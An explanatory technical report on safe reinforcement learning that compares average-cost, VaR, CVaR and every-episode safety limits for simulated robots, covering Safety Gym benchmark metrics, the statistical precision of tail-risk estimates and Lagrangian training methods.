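# Average-cost and worst-case safety limits in reinforcement learning: what continuous-control experiments show

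## What does a limit on average cost require, and what does a worst-case limit require?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. In continuous control the agent moves a body, usually a simulated robot, and its actions are real numbers, such as the torque on a joint. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which measures what the designer wants to keep rare, such as time inside a hazard zone, contact with an obstacle, or running above a speed limit. The agent then has to get as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within a limit.

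The same trained robot can incur different costs on different runs, so a designer may limit either the average cost over many runs or the cost of the worst runs. A robot that meets the first limit can far exceed the second. Most training methods limit the average. Experiments on simulated robots have compared the two limits, but their results are hard to interpret without exact definitions.

### The constrained Markov decision process

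A policy is the agent's rule for acting: given the current state (positions, velocities, sensor readings), it supplies a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one run of the policy, from a starting state until the task ends or the time runs out. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the two totals of an episode τ as

R(τ) = Σ rₜ and C(τ) = Σ cₜ,

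where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. R is the return and C the episode cost. Their tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps and a budget d of 25. In the navigation tasks the cost at each step is the number of kinds of violation under way at that moment. In the locomotion tasks it is one whenever the robot exceeds a speed threshold and zero otherwise. A budget of 25 therefore allows a running robot to speed for 25 steps out of 1,000.

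Episode cost, C, is random because the starting layout varies, the policy may choose its actions partly at random, and the physics may include noise. To turn a budget into a constraint, the designer must therefore choose which summary of C's distribution the budget limits.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function, the cost function, the distribution of starting states, the maximum length of an episode and the budget. Its standard problem is

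maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy can produce. This is the average-cost limit.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a limit on average cost among the most popular formulations and attribute its popularity to its mathematical form. Average cost has the same structure as average return, so for any weight λ, the long-run value of "reward minus λ times cost" equals the value of the reward minus λ times the value of the cost. An algorithm that can maximise reward can therefore maximise this combination too, and training methods use this by adjusting λ until the limit holds.

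Many papers also discount costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below one. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Tetteh and Fleming discount costs during training but evaluate the finished policy on undiscounted sums. From here on, C means the undiscounted sum.

### Three stricter limits

A value-at-risk limit, or VaR limit, bounds how often an episode may go over budget:

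P(C > d) ≤ ε.

Engineers call the inequality above a chance constraint. The value at risk is the smallest number that episode cost exceeds with probability at most ε. Keeping the value at risk at or below d is equivalent to satisfying the inequality (Tangri and Calliess, 2026, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*).

A limit on conditional value at risk, or CVaR, bounds the average cost of the worst episodes. Let q(u) be the quantile function of episode cost: the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes do not exceed. For a tail fraction α,

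CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

and the limit is CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. In words: rank the episodes by cost, keep the worst fraction α, and average them. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when this average, taken over the worst tenth of its test episodes, is within the budget.

The strictest limit on episode cost requires the total cost C to stay within the budget d with probability 1, written P(C ≤ d) = 1. Wachi and colleagues call this the almost-sure cumulative constraint. It is equivalent to requiring, at every step, that the next cost not exceed the remaining budget.

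Notation in this literature is easy to misread. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses α for a confidence level, so its 0.9 corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.1 in this report. A verbal description in the paper refers to the worst α-fraction, but the formula averages the worst 1 − α. For chance constraints, the paper uses α for the cost threshold and β for the permitted probability.

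### One policy under four limits

Tetteh and Fleming give an example of a policy that meets an average-cost limit but not a worst-case limit. The budget is 25. The policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, so its average cost is 10.

The mean cost is 10, well below the budget of 25, so the policy meets the average-cost limit. One episode in ten goes over budget, so the policy just meets a VaR limit with ε = 0.1 and would fail one with ε = 0.05. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, four times the budget, so it fails a CVaR limit at that level. It also fails the rule that every episode stay within budget.

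If each of the ten bad episodes has a cost of 240 instead of 100, the mean rises to 24 and the violation probability stays the same. The policy still meets the limits on both, but its CVaR rises from 100 to 240.

The example also shows why the definition above uses an integral of quantiles. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR as the average of C given that C is at least q(1 − α). The two definitions agree for a smooth distribution, but here q(0.9) is zero because exactly 90% of episodes have zero cost. Every episode has a cost of at least zero, so the conditional average is 10, the average over all episodes instead of the worst 10%. *WCSAC* avoids this problem in practice by modelling the cost as a bell curve, but counts of violating steps are whole numbers and are often zero.

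Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn of the same misreading in finance. They describe how to avoid it by splitting the group of equal outcomes and including only enough of it to fill the tail. At α = 0.15, the worst 15 episodes in the example are the ten with a cost of 100 and five of the ninety with a cost of zero, so their average cost is 66.7.

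There is a second exact formula, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, and which several training methods use:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[max(C − ν, 0)] }.

In the example, any ν between 0 and 100 gives ν + 10 × 0.1 × (100 − ν) = 100, so the answer is again 100. The formula replaces sorting episodes with an ordinary average and one extra number to tune.

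### How the limits nest

Most of the relations between the limits follow from the fact that the quantile function q never decreases. CVaR_α is the average of q from 1 − α to 1, so it cannot be lower than q(1 − α), the value at the start of that range. If CVaR_α is within the budget d, then q(1 − α) is too, and at most a share α of episodes can exceed d. The CVaR limit therefore implies the VaR limit at the same level. It also implies the average-cost limit, because the average of q over its highest stretch cannot be lower than its average over the whole range, which is the mean cost. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002), which uses "expected shortfall" for CVaR, proves more generally that CVaR never falls as the tail fraction α shrinks. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the highest cost the policy can incur as α approaches zero. If every episode stays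 within budget, every quantile does too, so the policy meets all four limits.

A policy can meet either the average-cost limit or the VaR limit without meeting the other. The table shows five hypothetical policies, with 100 episodes as the whole distribution, d = 25, and α = ε = 0.1.

| Costs of 100 episodes | Mean | Over budget | CVaR | Highest | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all cost 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 | all four |
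| 90 cost 0, 9 cost 20, 1 costs 70 | 2.5 | 1% | 25 | 70 | average, VaR, CVaR |
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 | average, VaR |
| 50 cost 0, 50 cost 40 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 40 | average only |
| 95 cost 0, 5 cost 600 | 30 | 5% | 300 | 600 | VaR only |

The second row is a tail-safe policy that still goes far over budget once in a hundred episodes.

In the other direction, from the mean to the tail, the guarantee is weak but not empty. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so q(u) is never negative, and

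CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du over [1 − α, 1]
≤ (1/α) ∫ q(u) du over [0, 1] = E[C]/α.

Equality holds when every episode outside the tail has zero cost, as in the 90/10 case, where 10/0.1 = 100. A policy that just meets an average-cost limit of 25 may therefore have a CVaR as high as 250 at α = 0.1. Conversely, any policy with a mean cost of at most 2.5 is tail-safe at a budget of 25, whatever its cost distribution. This condition is often far stricter than necessary. For example, a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode is also tail-safe, though its mean is four times as high. A designer can always control the tail by tightening the average limit, but how much return this sacrifices is an open question.

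An average-cost limit can guarantee even less about the probability of a violation. Yang and colleagues construct a two-step task in which each move earns one unit of reward and one unit of cost, with a budget of 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8 and meets the average-cost limit, but with probability 0.81 it moves twice, for a cost of 2, and exceeds the budget. The excess is only 0.05, so this example doesn't show how severe violations can be, as the 90/10 policy does.

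Whether a limit applies to an average or a probability also depends on how the designer defines cost. Tangri and Calliess point out that a VaR limit is formally an average-cost limit on a different cost, which is 1 for an episode that goes over budget and 0 otherwise. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that must keep its probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode below a threshold. They observe that this requirement is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost, although with a suitable choice of cost, meeting the limit ensures that the requirement is met.

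The survey by Wachi and colleagues covers the simplest case, the choice between limiting the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and limiting the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. The probability is at most the expected number of steps, so an average limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode keeps the collision probability at or below 1%. An average limit of 25 unsafe steps doesn't limit the collision probability, because a robot could collide in every episode and still meet it. A 1% limit on collision probability, in turn, doesn't keep the average at 0.01 steps. A robot that collides in one episode out of a hundred and then stays pressed against the obstacle for 500 steps meets the 1% limit but averages five unsafe steps per episode.

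### What "worst-case" refers to

In most of this literature, methods called "worst-case" limit CVaR. Yang and colleagues' Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, for example, has a risk level α that runs from near zero to one, and at one the "worst case" is the ordinary average. A policy that satisfies such a limit can still have single episodes far over budget, as in the second row of the table.

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, uses "worst-case" more strictly, to mean that a constraint holds in every possible future, however unlikely. This corresponds to the every-episode limit. Tangri and Calliess use the term differently, for an upper bound on how far one training update can overshoot the constraint, and elsewhere for the least favourable cost distribution with a given mean and variance.

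All four limits describe episodes drawn from one environment with fixed transition probabilities, and the bad episodes are unlucky draws from it. The term "worst case" is most likely to mislead readers who take it to include changes in the environment's dynamics. A robust worst case does include such changes, such as lower friction, a heavier payload or a delayed sensor. Rockafellar describes robust optimisation as an attempt to avoid committing to one probability distribution.

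The two ideas are mathematically related, because CVaR equals the highest mean cost obtainable by reweighting the episodes so that none counts more than 1/α times its original weight. But reweighting cannot produce a failure that never happens under the original dynamics. A robot that stays within its cost limit in every simulated episode may still slip on a wet floor that the simulator never included, and none of the four limits protects against that.

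### The case for each limit

An average is easier to estimate than CVaR because the mean of 100 test episodes uses all of them, while CVaR at α = 0.1 uses only the worst ten. Tangri and Calliess find that estimators of CVaR, and those that count violations, become unstable as the permitted violation probability shrinks, and a cautious designer would want that probability to be small.

An average is also the right quantity for harms that add up. If the cost measures gearbox wear, and 100 units in one episode do the same damage as 10 units in each of ten episodes, then an operator who runs the robot thousands of times can ignore how the wear is distributed across episodes. Rockafellar accepts expectations for long-run operation, where ups and downs cancel, but calls them "generally ridiculous" as constraints on the safety of a structure or the avoidance of bankruptcy.

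In his examples, unlike the gearbox case, a later good outcome does not repair an earlier bad one. A robot that shatters its arm in one episode has no further episodes to average with, and if it strikes a bystander, the ninety clean runs before do not lessen the injury. Tail limits suit such harms. They also suit harms that grow faster than the number of violations, as when a hundred consecutive steps in a fire do much more than ten times the damage of ten.

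Even when harm grows out of proportion to the measured cost, a limit on average cost can work in principle if the cost function gives catastrophic episodes their true weight. The VaR limit, for example, can be written as a limit on the mean of an indicator cost. In practice, designers rarely know how much weight to give a catastrophic episode. The benchmarks count violating steps and score each one the same. A tail limit crudely corrects for this without requiring designers to decide how much worse a catastrophe is.

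The choice between the two common tail limits, VaR and CVaR, depends on whether the severity of a violation matters. Chow and colleagues recommend VaR where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision, since a robot has either hit the obstacle or not. Where violations vary in severity, Rockafellar objects that a stated probability of compliance doesn't show whether the remaining cases bring an inconvenience or a disaster. CVaR accounts for severity, but it depends more heavily on the far tail, where data are scarcest. Sarykalin and colleagues report that VaR estimates are statistically more stable for this reason. They also report that CVaR behaves better mathematically, because it is continuous and convex in the quantities a portfolio manager controls. Only part of this advantage carries over to robots, because episode cost is not a convex function of a neural network's weights.

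A stricter limit allows fewer policies, so it can lower the best attainable return but cannot raise it. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure limits usually lower reward. The strictest limits may be impossible to satisfy. Rockafellar mentions structures that no design can make safe in every storm or earthquake. Similarly, no policy can satisfy such a limit in a navigation task if some random layout leaves the robot no safe route.

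A worst-case limit can also be met without reducing return. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a small task in which the action "left" brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and "right" ends the accumulation. The best policy under a limit of 5 on every episode goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always exactly 5. The best policy under an average limit c goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step. With c set to 5, both policies earn an average return of 5 at an average damage of 5, but under the second, about a third of episodes exceed 5, and the worst tenth have an average damage of 17.6. The every-episode policy avoids this spread, but it has to keep count of the damage already done.

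## How do the benchmarks measure violations and tail risk, and how precisely?

These limits apply to the whole distribution of episode cost, which experimenters must estimate from a sample of episodes. Most published comparisons take their episodes from two related collections of simulated tasks, Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. The rules for counting cost in these benchmarks define what a violation is, and the precision of a tail-risk estimate depends on the number of test episodes.

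### The tasks and their costs

OpenAI published the older collection, Safety Gym, in November 2019. The release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), emphasizes agents that respect safety constraints during training, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the details. Every task places a robot on a floor scattered with things to avoid. The simplest robot, Point, has one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them to turn or to go straight. The constrained training methods that Ray and colleagues tried failed on a third robot, the four-legged Doggo, and Tetteh and Fleming leave it out.

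In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons lights up, and in Push, it moves a box to a marked spot. The robot earns reward for progress and for completion. The dangers are hazards (circles on the ground that the robot can drive through), vases (fragile objects it must not touch or shift), pillars and "gremlins" (moving objects). In Button, pressing a wrong button also counts as a violation. The number at the end of a task's name gives the density of dangers, from 0 for none to 2 for many. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the Goal task with a moderate number of hazards and one vase, though hitting that vase doesn't count as a violation. The layout changes before every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

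Ray and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every step with at least one violation, so a 1,000-step episode has a maximum cost of 1,000. Tetteh and Fleming instead assign a cost of 2 to a step in which the robot touches a gremlin while standing in a hazard. Both rules assign the same cost at the edge of a hazard as at its centre. Safety Gym does not prescribe a cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose 25 per episode for their own experiments, which allows violations in 2.5% of the steps, and many later experiments have used the same limit.

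In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym because the software connecting it to its physics simulator had lost support after 2021. They added robots, tasks with camera input, tasks for several agents, and running tasks with a speed limit. The runners that matter most here are HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, simulated robots that have one to four legs and earn more reward the faster they go.

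Ji and colleagues describe the running cost as the size of the robot's velocity, but the Safety-Gymnasium documentation page *Safe Velocity* gives the rule described earlier, a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold. The published results fit the documentation's rule. In Ji and colleagues' table, HalfCheetah without a constraint has a mean episode cost of 933, which is plausible as a count of speeding steps out of 1,000 but far too low as a sum of speeds.

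The speed threshold is half the top speed that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that ignores cost, reaches after a million training steps. For HalfCheetah, the threshold is 3.21. A small increase in cruising speed, from 3.20 to 3.22, can therefore raise an episode's cost from zero to the maximum of 1,000. The cost does not depend on how far the robot exceeds the threshold.

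The thresholds also depend on the task version. Hopper's threshold rose from 0.373 in version 0 to 0.740 in version 1, and HalfCheetah's rose from 2.88 to 3.21. A Hopper that runs steadily at 0.6 violates the version 0 limit at every step but never violates the version 1 limit, so its costs are hard to interpret unless the paper names the version. The software package has its own version numbers. Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium*, a vulnerability database entry, lists 1.2.1, from August 2023, as the latest release, and Tetteh and Fleming ran their 2026 experiments on 1.0.0.

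### The standard metrics

Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements: the mean return, the mean episode cost, and the cost rate, which is

ρ = (sum of all costs during training) / (number of training steps).

Mean return and mean episode cost describe a policy at one moment, while the cost rate covers the whole training run, including the agent's mistakes while learning. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the budget. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so even a run that meets this standard may include 250,000 steps in violation.

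The benchmarks rank any policy that exceeds the cost budget below every policy that meets it, and compare return and cost rate only among those that meet it. When they combine several tasks, they count only each task's excess over the budget d, max(0, mean cost − d), so a very low cost on one task cannot cancel a violation on another. Within a single task, low-cost episodes can still offset high-cost ones, because the excess is calculated from the mean.

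A low mean cost can also come from a robot that does nothing. On DoggoGoal2, seven of the eight constrained methods in Ji and colleagues' results have a mean cost of zero and returns below 0.1, while unconstrained PPO has a return of 42. A cost figure therefore needs the return beside it, to show whether the policy does the task. Falling early can also keep the cost low in the running tasks, because Hopper, Ant and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls. A robot that falls after 50 steps can exceed the speed limit on at most 50 steps, and the fall itself adds nothing to the safety cost.

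The cost rate does not show when violations occur during training. If the first 1,000 of 10,000 training episodes each have a cost of 250 and the rest have none, the rate is 0.025, the same as if every episode had a cost of 25. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings up and down can have the same rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. They also note that a much longer run can reduce the effect of early costs on the rate.

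An agent's safety during training can differ widely from its safety afterwards. In Ray and colleagues' experiments on 18 tasks, PPO with an adjustable cost penalty finished with an average excess cost only 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but its cost rate over training was nearly a quarter of unconstrained PPO's. Someone who trains in a simulator and deploys only the finished policy can ignore the cost rate during training, but on a physical robot those violations would involve real equipment or people. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark comparisons use only the return and cost of the final policy.

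Training logs also give a poor estimate of the final policy's tail risk. Ray and colleagues updated Point and Car policies every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so the worst tenth of each policy's episodes is only three episodes. Getting 100 episodes from such a log requires combining four successive policies.

Ji and colleagues' tables give means from ten evaluation iterations, over several training seeds, and mark each result as within the budget or over it. One method, a trust-region algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, is marked within budget on PointButton2 with a mean cost of 24.94 and over it on HalfCheetah with 25.23. Ten evaluations are too few to separate costs this close to the budget. One chart goes beyond means and sorts the costs recorded during training into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. It shows how much a method's cost oscillates during training, but a finished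 policy can have a heavy tail even after a smooth training run.

### Metrics for the tail

The simplest tail metric is the share of n test episodes in which the cost C exceeds the budget d. It estimates the probability that a VaR limit caps and, like that limit, doesn't account for how far C exceeds d.

For CVaR at α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming run 100 episodes, sort the costs so that C₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ C₍₁₀₀₎, and compute

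estimated CVaR₀.₁ = (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10.

If α times n is not a whole number, the estimator must include a fraction of one more episode, as in the split described by Sarykalin and colleagues. Unlike the share of episodes over budget, CVaR accounts for severity, but it doesn't show how cost is distributed among the worst episodes. For example, with 100 episodes and α = 0.1, CVaR is 30 whether ten episodes cost 30 each or one costs 300, if all the others cost nothing. The share over budget is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second, so the two metrics are more useful together than either is alone.

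Few publications report either. Tetteh and Fleming found no shared evaluation of the tail across standard methods and tasks, so they designed their own, and their results show large tails in navigation. They point to one earlier set of CVaR measurements, which McCarthy and colleagues published in 2025 with a training method called ORAC, on altered versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Episodes there last 400 steps and the budget is 10, which allows the same 2.5% of steps in violation. However, the tail fractions are 0.5 and 0.25, and the choice of fraction can determine whether a policy passes. A policy that has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the rest has a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.5, 40 at α = 0.25 and 100 at α = 0.1. With a budget of 25, it passes only at α = 0.5. Keswani and colleagues' *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses an empirical CVaR during training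 but, according to Tetteh and Fleming, reports mean costs in its main benchmark results.

### Training on one quantity and testing another

A method can control the quantity it trains on without controlling the quantity the test measures, and discounting is one reason. Ji and colleagues define the constraint on a discounted sum with γ = 0.99, but their tables contain costs above 900. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to at most 100, however long the episode, so a discounted sum of zeros and ones cannot reach 900.

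A designer can convert an undiscounted cost budget into a discounted one if violations are spread evenly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that spends 2.5% of its steps in violation has an undiscounted cost of 25 over 1,000 steps and a discounted cost of about 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. The conversion fails when violations are uneven. Measured from the start of the episode, 25 violations in the first 25 steps have a discounted cost of about 22, while the same violations in the last 25 steps have a discounted cost of about 0.001. Many training methods reduce this problem by predicting future cost from every state the robot visits. Late violations then strongly affect the predictions for the states just before them, but the sum of these predictions is still a different quantity from episode cost.

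Many CVaR methods use a cost critic that predicts the distribution of future cost from a given state and action. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this differs from the variation in total cost between episodes, which their test measures. Suppose that one layout in ten forces the robot through a hazard for 100 steps, the other nine are harmless, and nothing is random once the layout is fixed. Without discounting, the future cost at the start of an episode is certain to be 100 in the bad layout and 0 in the others. A perfect critic that observes the whole layout therefore predicts no spread, so its predicted tail equals its predicted mean, and the average over starting states is 10. The CVaR across episodes, taken over the worst tenth, is 100.

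As in that example, the average of the CVaRs of several equal-sized groups never exceeds the CVaR of all the groups combined. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which takes a minimum over ν. Separate calculations can use a different ν for each group, while the combined calculation must use the same ν for all of them, and that restriction cannot lower the minimum. A training method that penalises the tail state by state can therefore underestimate the tail across episodes even when its predictions are exact. The size of the underestimate depends on the source of the randomness. If most of the variation comes from the layout, and the robot can observe the layout, the state-by-state tail may add little information beyond the mean.

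Training and testing also differ in how the policy picks its actions. During training it usually picks them partly at random, to explore. Tetteh and Fleming test with the mean action, which removes this randomness. That can lower the cost, because a robot passing close to a hazard no longer jitters into it. It can also raise the cost, because a robot wedged against a pillar may repeat the same push for the rest of the episode when a random movement would have freed it. In one of their Ant runs, the training return was 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the finished policy scored −628 when tested with mean actions. The two measurements come from different points in training, so the change of actions may not have caused the drop, but a good training return did not guarantee a good final policy.

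When the policy acts deterministically and the simulated physics has no noise, test episodes differ only in how they start and in any random events programmed into the task. Navigation tasks still vary a lot because each episode has a new layout. In running tasks, the robot starts from nearly the same position on the same empty floor, so a narrow cost distribution may partly reflect how little the test varies.

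### The precision of 100 episodes

Consider again the policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.01 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 100, four times the budget. In a test of 100 independent episodes the estimate is 100 times the number of bad episodes that happen to occur:

| Bad episodes in the test | Probability | Estimated CVaR | Verdict at d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
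| 0 | 36.6% | 0 | tail-safe |
| 1 | 37.0% | 100 | unsafe |
| 2 | 18.5% | 200 | unsafe |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 300 or more | unsafe |

If each episode has a 1% chance of being bad, the probability that 100 independent episodes include no bad one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A dangerous policy would therefore pass more than a third of such tests, with an estimated CVaR of exactly zero. In a test without a bad episode, the mean cost and the share of episodes over budget are also zero. When nearly all the cost comes from rare episodes, the mean is as hard to estimate as the tail.

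The same 100 episodes give a much more precise estimate of CVaR when the cost distribution is smoother. If episode cost follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 25, in which high costs become steadily rarer, the true CVaR is 83 and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 11, or 13%. The standard error of the mean is 2.5, or 10%. For such a policy, ten tail episodes are enough to establish that the tail is far over budget. However, an experimenter cannot be sure from the sample alone which kind of distribution produced it.

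The estimator also underestimates CVaR on average. The 90/10 policy from the previous section has a CVaR of 100. If a test contains eight of its 100-cost episodes, the estimate is 80. If it contains twelve, the estimate is still 100, because the tail includes only ten episodes. Since the estimate can fall below 100 but not rise above it, it averages about 88 over many tests. The bias is general, though often smaller. For the exponential policy, it is about 1%. A policy whose measured CVaR is just under the budget may therefore have a true CVaR above it.

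A confidence interval would express this uncertainty, and there are several ways to build one. When the costs near the edge of the tail vary smoothly, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula leads to an approximate standard error,

(1/α) × SD[max(C − ν, 0)] / √n,

where SD is the standard deviation over test episodes and ν is the estimated 90% quantile. Another common approach, the bootstrap, draws many new samples of 100 from the 100 recorded costs, with repeats allowed, and looks at how much the CVaR varies among them. Both fail in the case that matters most. If every recorded cost is zero, the standard deviation is zero and so is every resampled CVaR, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

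A safer interval has to allow for events that did not occur in the test. After 100 episodes without a bad outcome, a bad-episode rate of up to about 3% remains compatible with the data at 95% confidence, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If a bad episode can have a cost of up to 1,000, the CVaR could then be nearly 300, about twelve times the budget. To rule out a CVaR above 25 without assuming anything about the shape of the tail, the experimenter needs to rule out a bad-episode rate above 0.25%, which takes about 1,200 consecutive episodes with no cost. At 1,000 steps each, the test would be longer than the million-step training runs that Tetteh and Fleming evaluate. Knowledge of the task can reduce the number of episodes needed, for instance if the dynamics make a cost of 1,000 impossible.

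If 10 of 100 test episodes go over budget, the result is compatible with a true violation probability of about 5% to 18%. A test of that size therefore cannot distinguish a policy that meets a 10% VaR limit from one that moderately exceeds it.

Tetteh and Fleming list the ten-episode tail as a limitation of their study. Their ± figures describe the spread between training runs, and they give no separate interval for sampling error within a run. This weakness matters less for the failures they report than for the successes. A navigation policy with an estimated CVaR of 350 did incur costs of that size, but an estimate near zero could be too low if the 100 episodes missed rare, high-cost outcomes.

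### Several training runs

Training the same method with different random seeds can produce very different policies, so researchers repeat the training with several seeds. Ray and colleagues used three, as did Tetteh and Fleming in most of their comparisons. The CVaR then depends on whether it is calculated over the pooled episodes or calculated for each seed and averaged. Suppose that three seeds produce policies with costs of 0, 0 and 100 in every episode, and that each policy runs 100 test episodes. The worst tenth of the 300 pooled episodes consists of 30 episodes from the third policy, so the pooled CVaR is 100. The CVaRs for the separate seeds are 0, 0 and 100, which average 33. The mean episode cost is 33 under either method. By the same inequality about groups, the pooled CVaR is always at least as high as the average when each seed has the same number of test episodes.

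Both calculations are correct. The pooled figure describes the risk to someone who trains one policy and deploys it without testing, since that person is exposed to both an unlucky training run and unlucky episodes. An operator who tests the finished policies first can discard the third one, so the separate values are the relevant ones. The average of 33 does not suit either purpose well because it describes none of the three policies.

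Tetteh and Fleming average the per-seed values, but in their main comparison they call a method safe only if it is tail-safe on every seed. Under this rule, PPO with a multiplier fails on both Hopper and Ant because at least one seed on each exceeds the budget of 25, even though its average CVaR is 18 on Hopper and 15 on Ant.

This stricter rule becomes harder to pass as the number of seeds grows. If each training run has a 90% chance of a tail-safe result, a method has a 73% chance of passing on three seeds and a 59% chance on five. On Walker2d, Tetteh and Fleming's own method ran on five seeds and failed because of a single seed at 28.3, while its competitors had to pass on only three. Testing on three seeds can also easily miss an unreliable method. A method that yields an unsafe policy in a fifth of its runs has a 51% chance of producing three safe ones.

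Extra seeds can also make up for short tests if the tests are independent. For the policy with a 1% chance of a 1,000-cost episode, the probability that three independent tests of 100 episodes all contain no such episode is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In Tetteh and Fleming's protocol, however, test episode number i always starts from the same random numbers, so every policy for a task is tested on the same 100 starting layouts. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but if the bad episodes come from rare layouts on which every policy fails, all three tests give the same result, and the probability of seeing no bad episode stays near 37%.

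The ± figures in published tables need careful reading for a similar reason. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a library of training methods, reports means and standard deviations. Tetteh and Fleming do too, and they calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of seeds. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the method's true average extends about three times their ± figure on each side, even assuming that results across seeds follow a bell curve. On PointPush1, for example, soft actor-critic with a multiplier has a CVaR of 76 ± 18, which gives an interval from about 21 to 131. That interval includes the budget of 25. All three tested policies still had a CVaR above the budget on the test episodes, because three numbers with that mean and standard deviation cannot include one below 50. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about what a fourth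 training run would produce.

Even a large number of seeds would not capture differences between implementations of the same algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared their implementation of FOCOPS, a method that limits average cost, with the original. On CarButton1, the mean cost was 1.2 times the limit with their implementation and 6.0 times the limit with the original.

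## How do training methods enforce each kind of limit?

Training improves a policy in many small steps, and a method enforces a limit by using an estimate of cost in each step. Methods for the average limit estimate the mean cost. Most tail methods estimate CVaR instead and leave the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged.

### Lagrangian methods

The most common approach charges the agent for cost at an adjustable price. Write J_R for a policy's expected return and J_C for its expected cost. The Lagrangian is

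L = J_R − λ (J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its mean cost.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)), where η is a step size. The price rises while cost is over budget and falls while it is under.
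3. Change the policy slightly to increase J_R − λ J_C.

PPO-Lagrangian applies this scheme to PPO, which learns only from episodes the current policy has just produced. PPO estimates each action's advantage, A_R, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average action in the same state. PPO-Lagrangian also estimates a cost advantage, A_C, and trains on A_R − λ A_C. An action that raises future cost by 2 therefore becomes more likely only if it raises future reward by more than 2λ.

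SAC-Lagrangian builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps in a replay buffer and reuses them, so it needs fewer new episodes. It trains a reward critic Q_r(s, a) and a cost critic Q_c(s, a), which predict the future reward and cost of taking action a in state s. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, the policy minimises the average of

β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ Q_c(s, a),

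where the first term rewards randomness in the choice of actions, to keep the agent exploring. The multiplier minimises the average of λ (d − Q_c(s, a)), so it rises when the predicted cost exceeds the budget. PPO-Lagrangian usually adjusts its multiplier from measured episode costs, while this version of SAC-Lagrangian relies on the critic's predictions.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does not accumulate a price over the course of training. At each update it looks for the best new policy close to the current one that also meets the cost limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the update from policy π_k to π_{k+1} as

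maximise E[A_R(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

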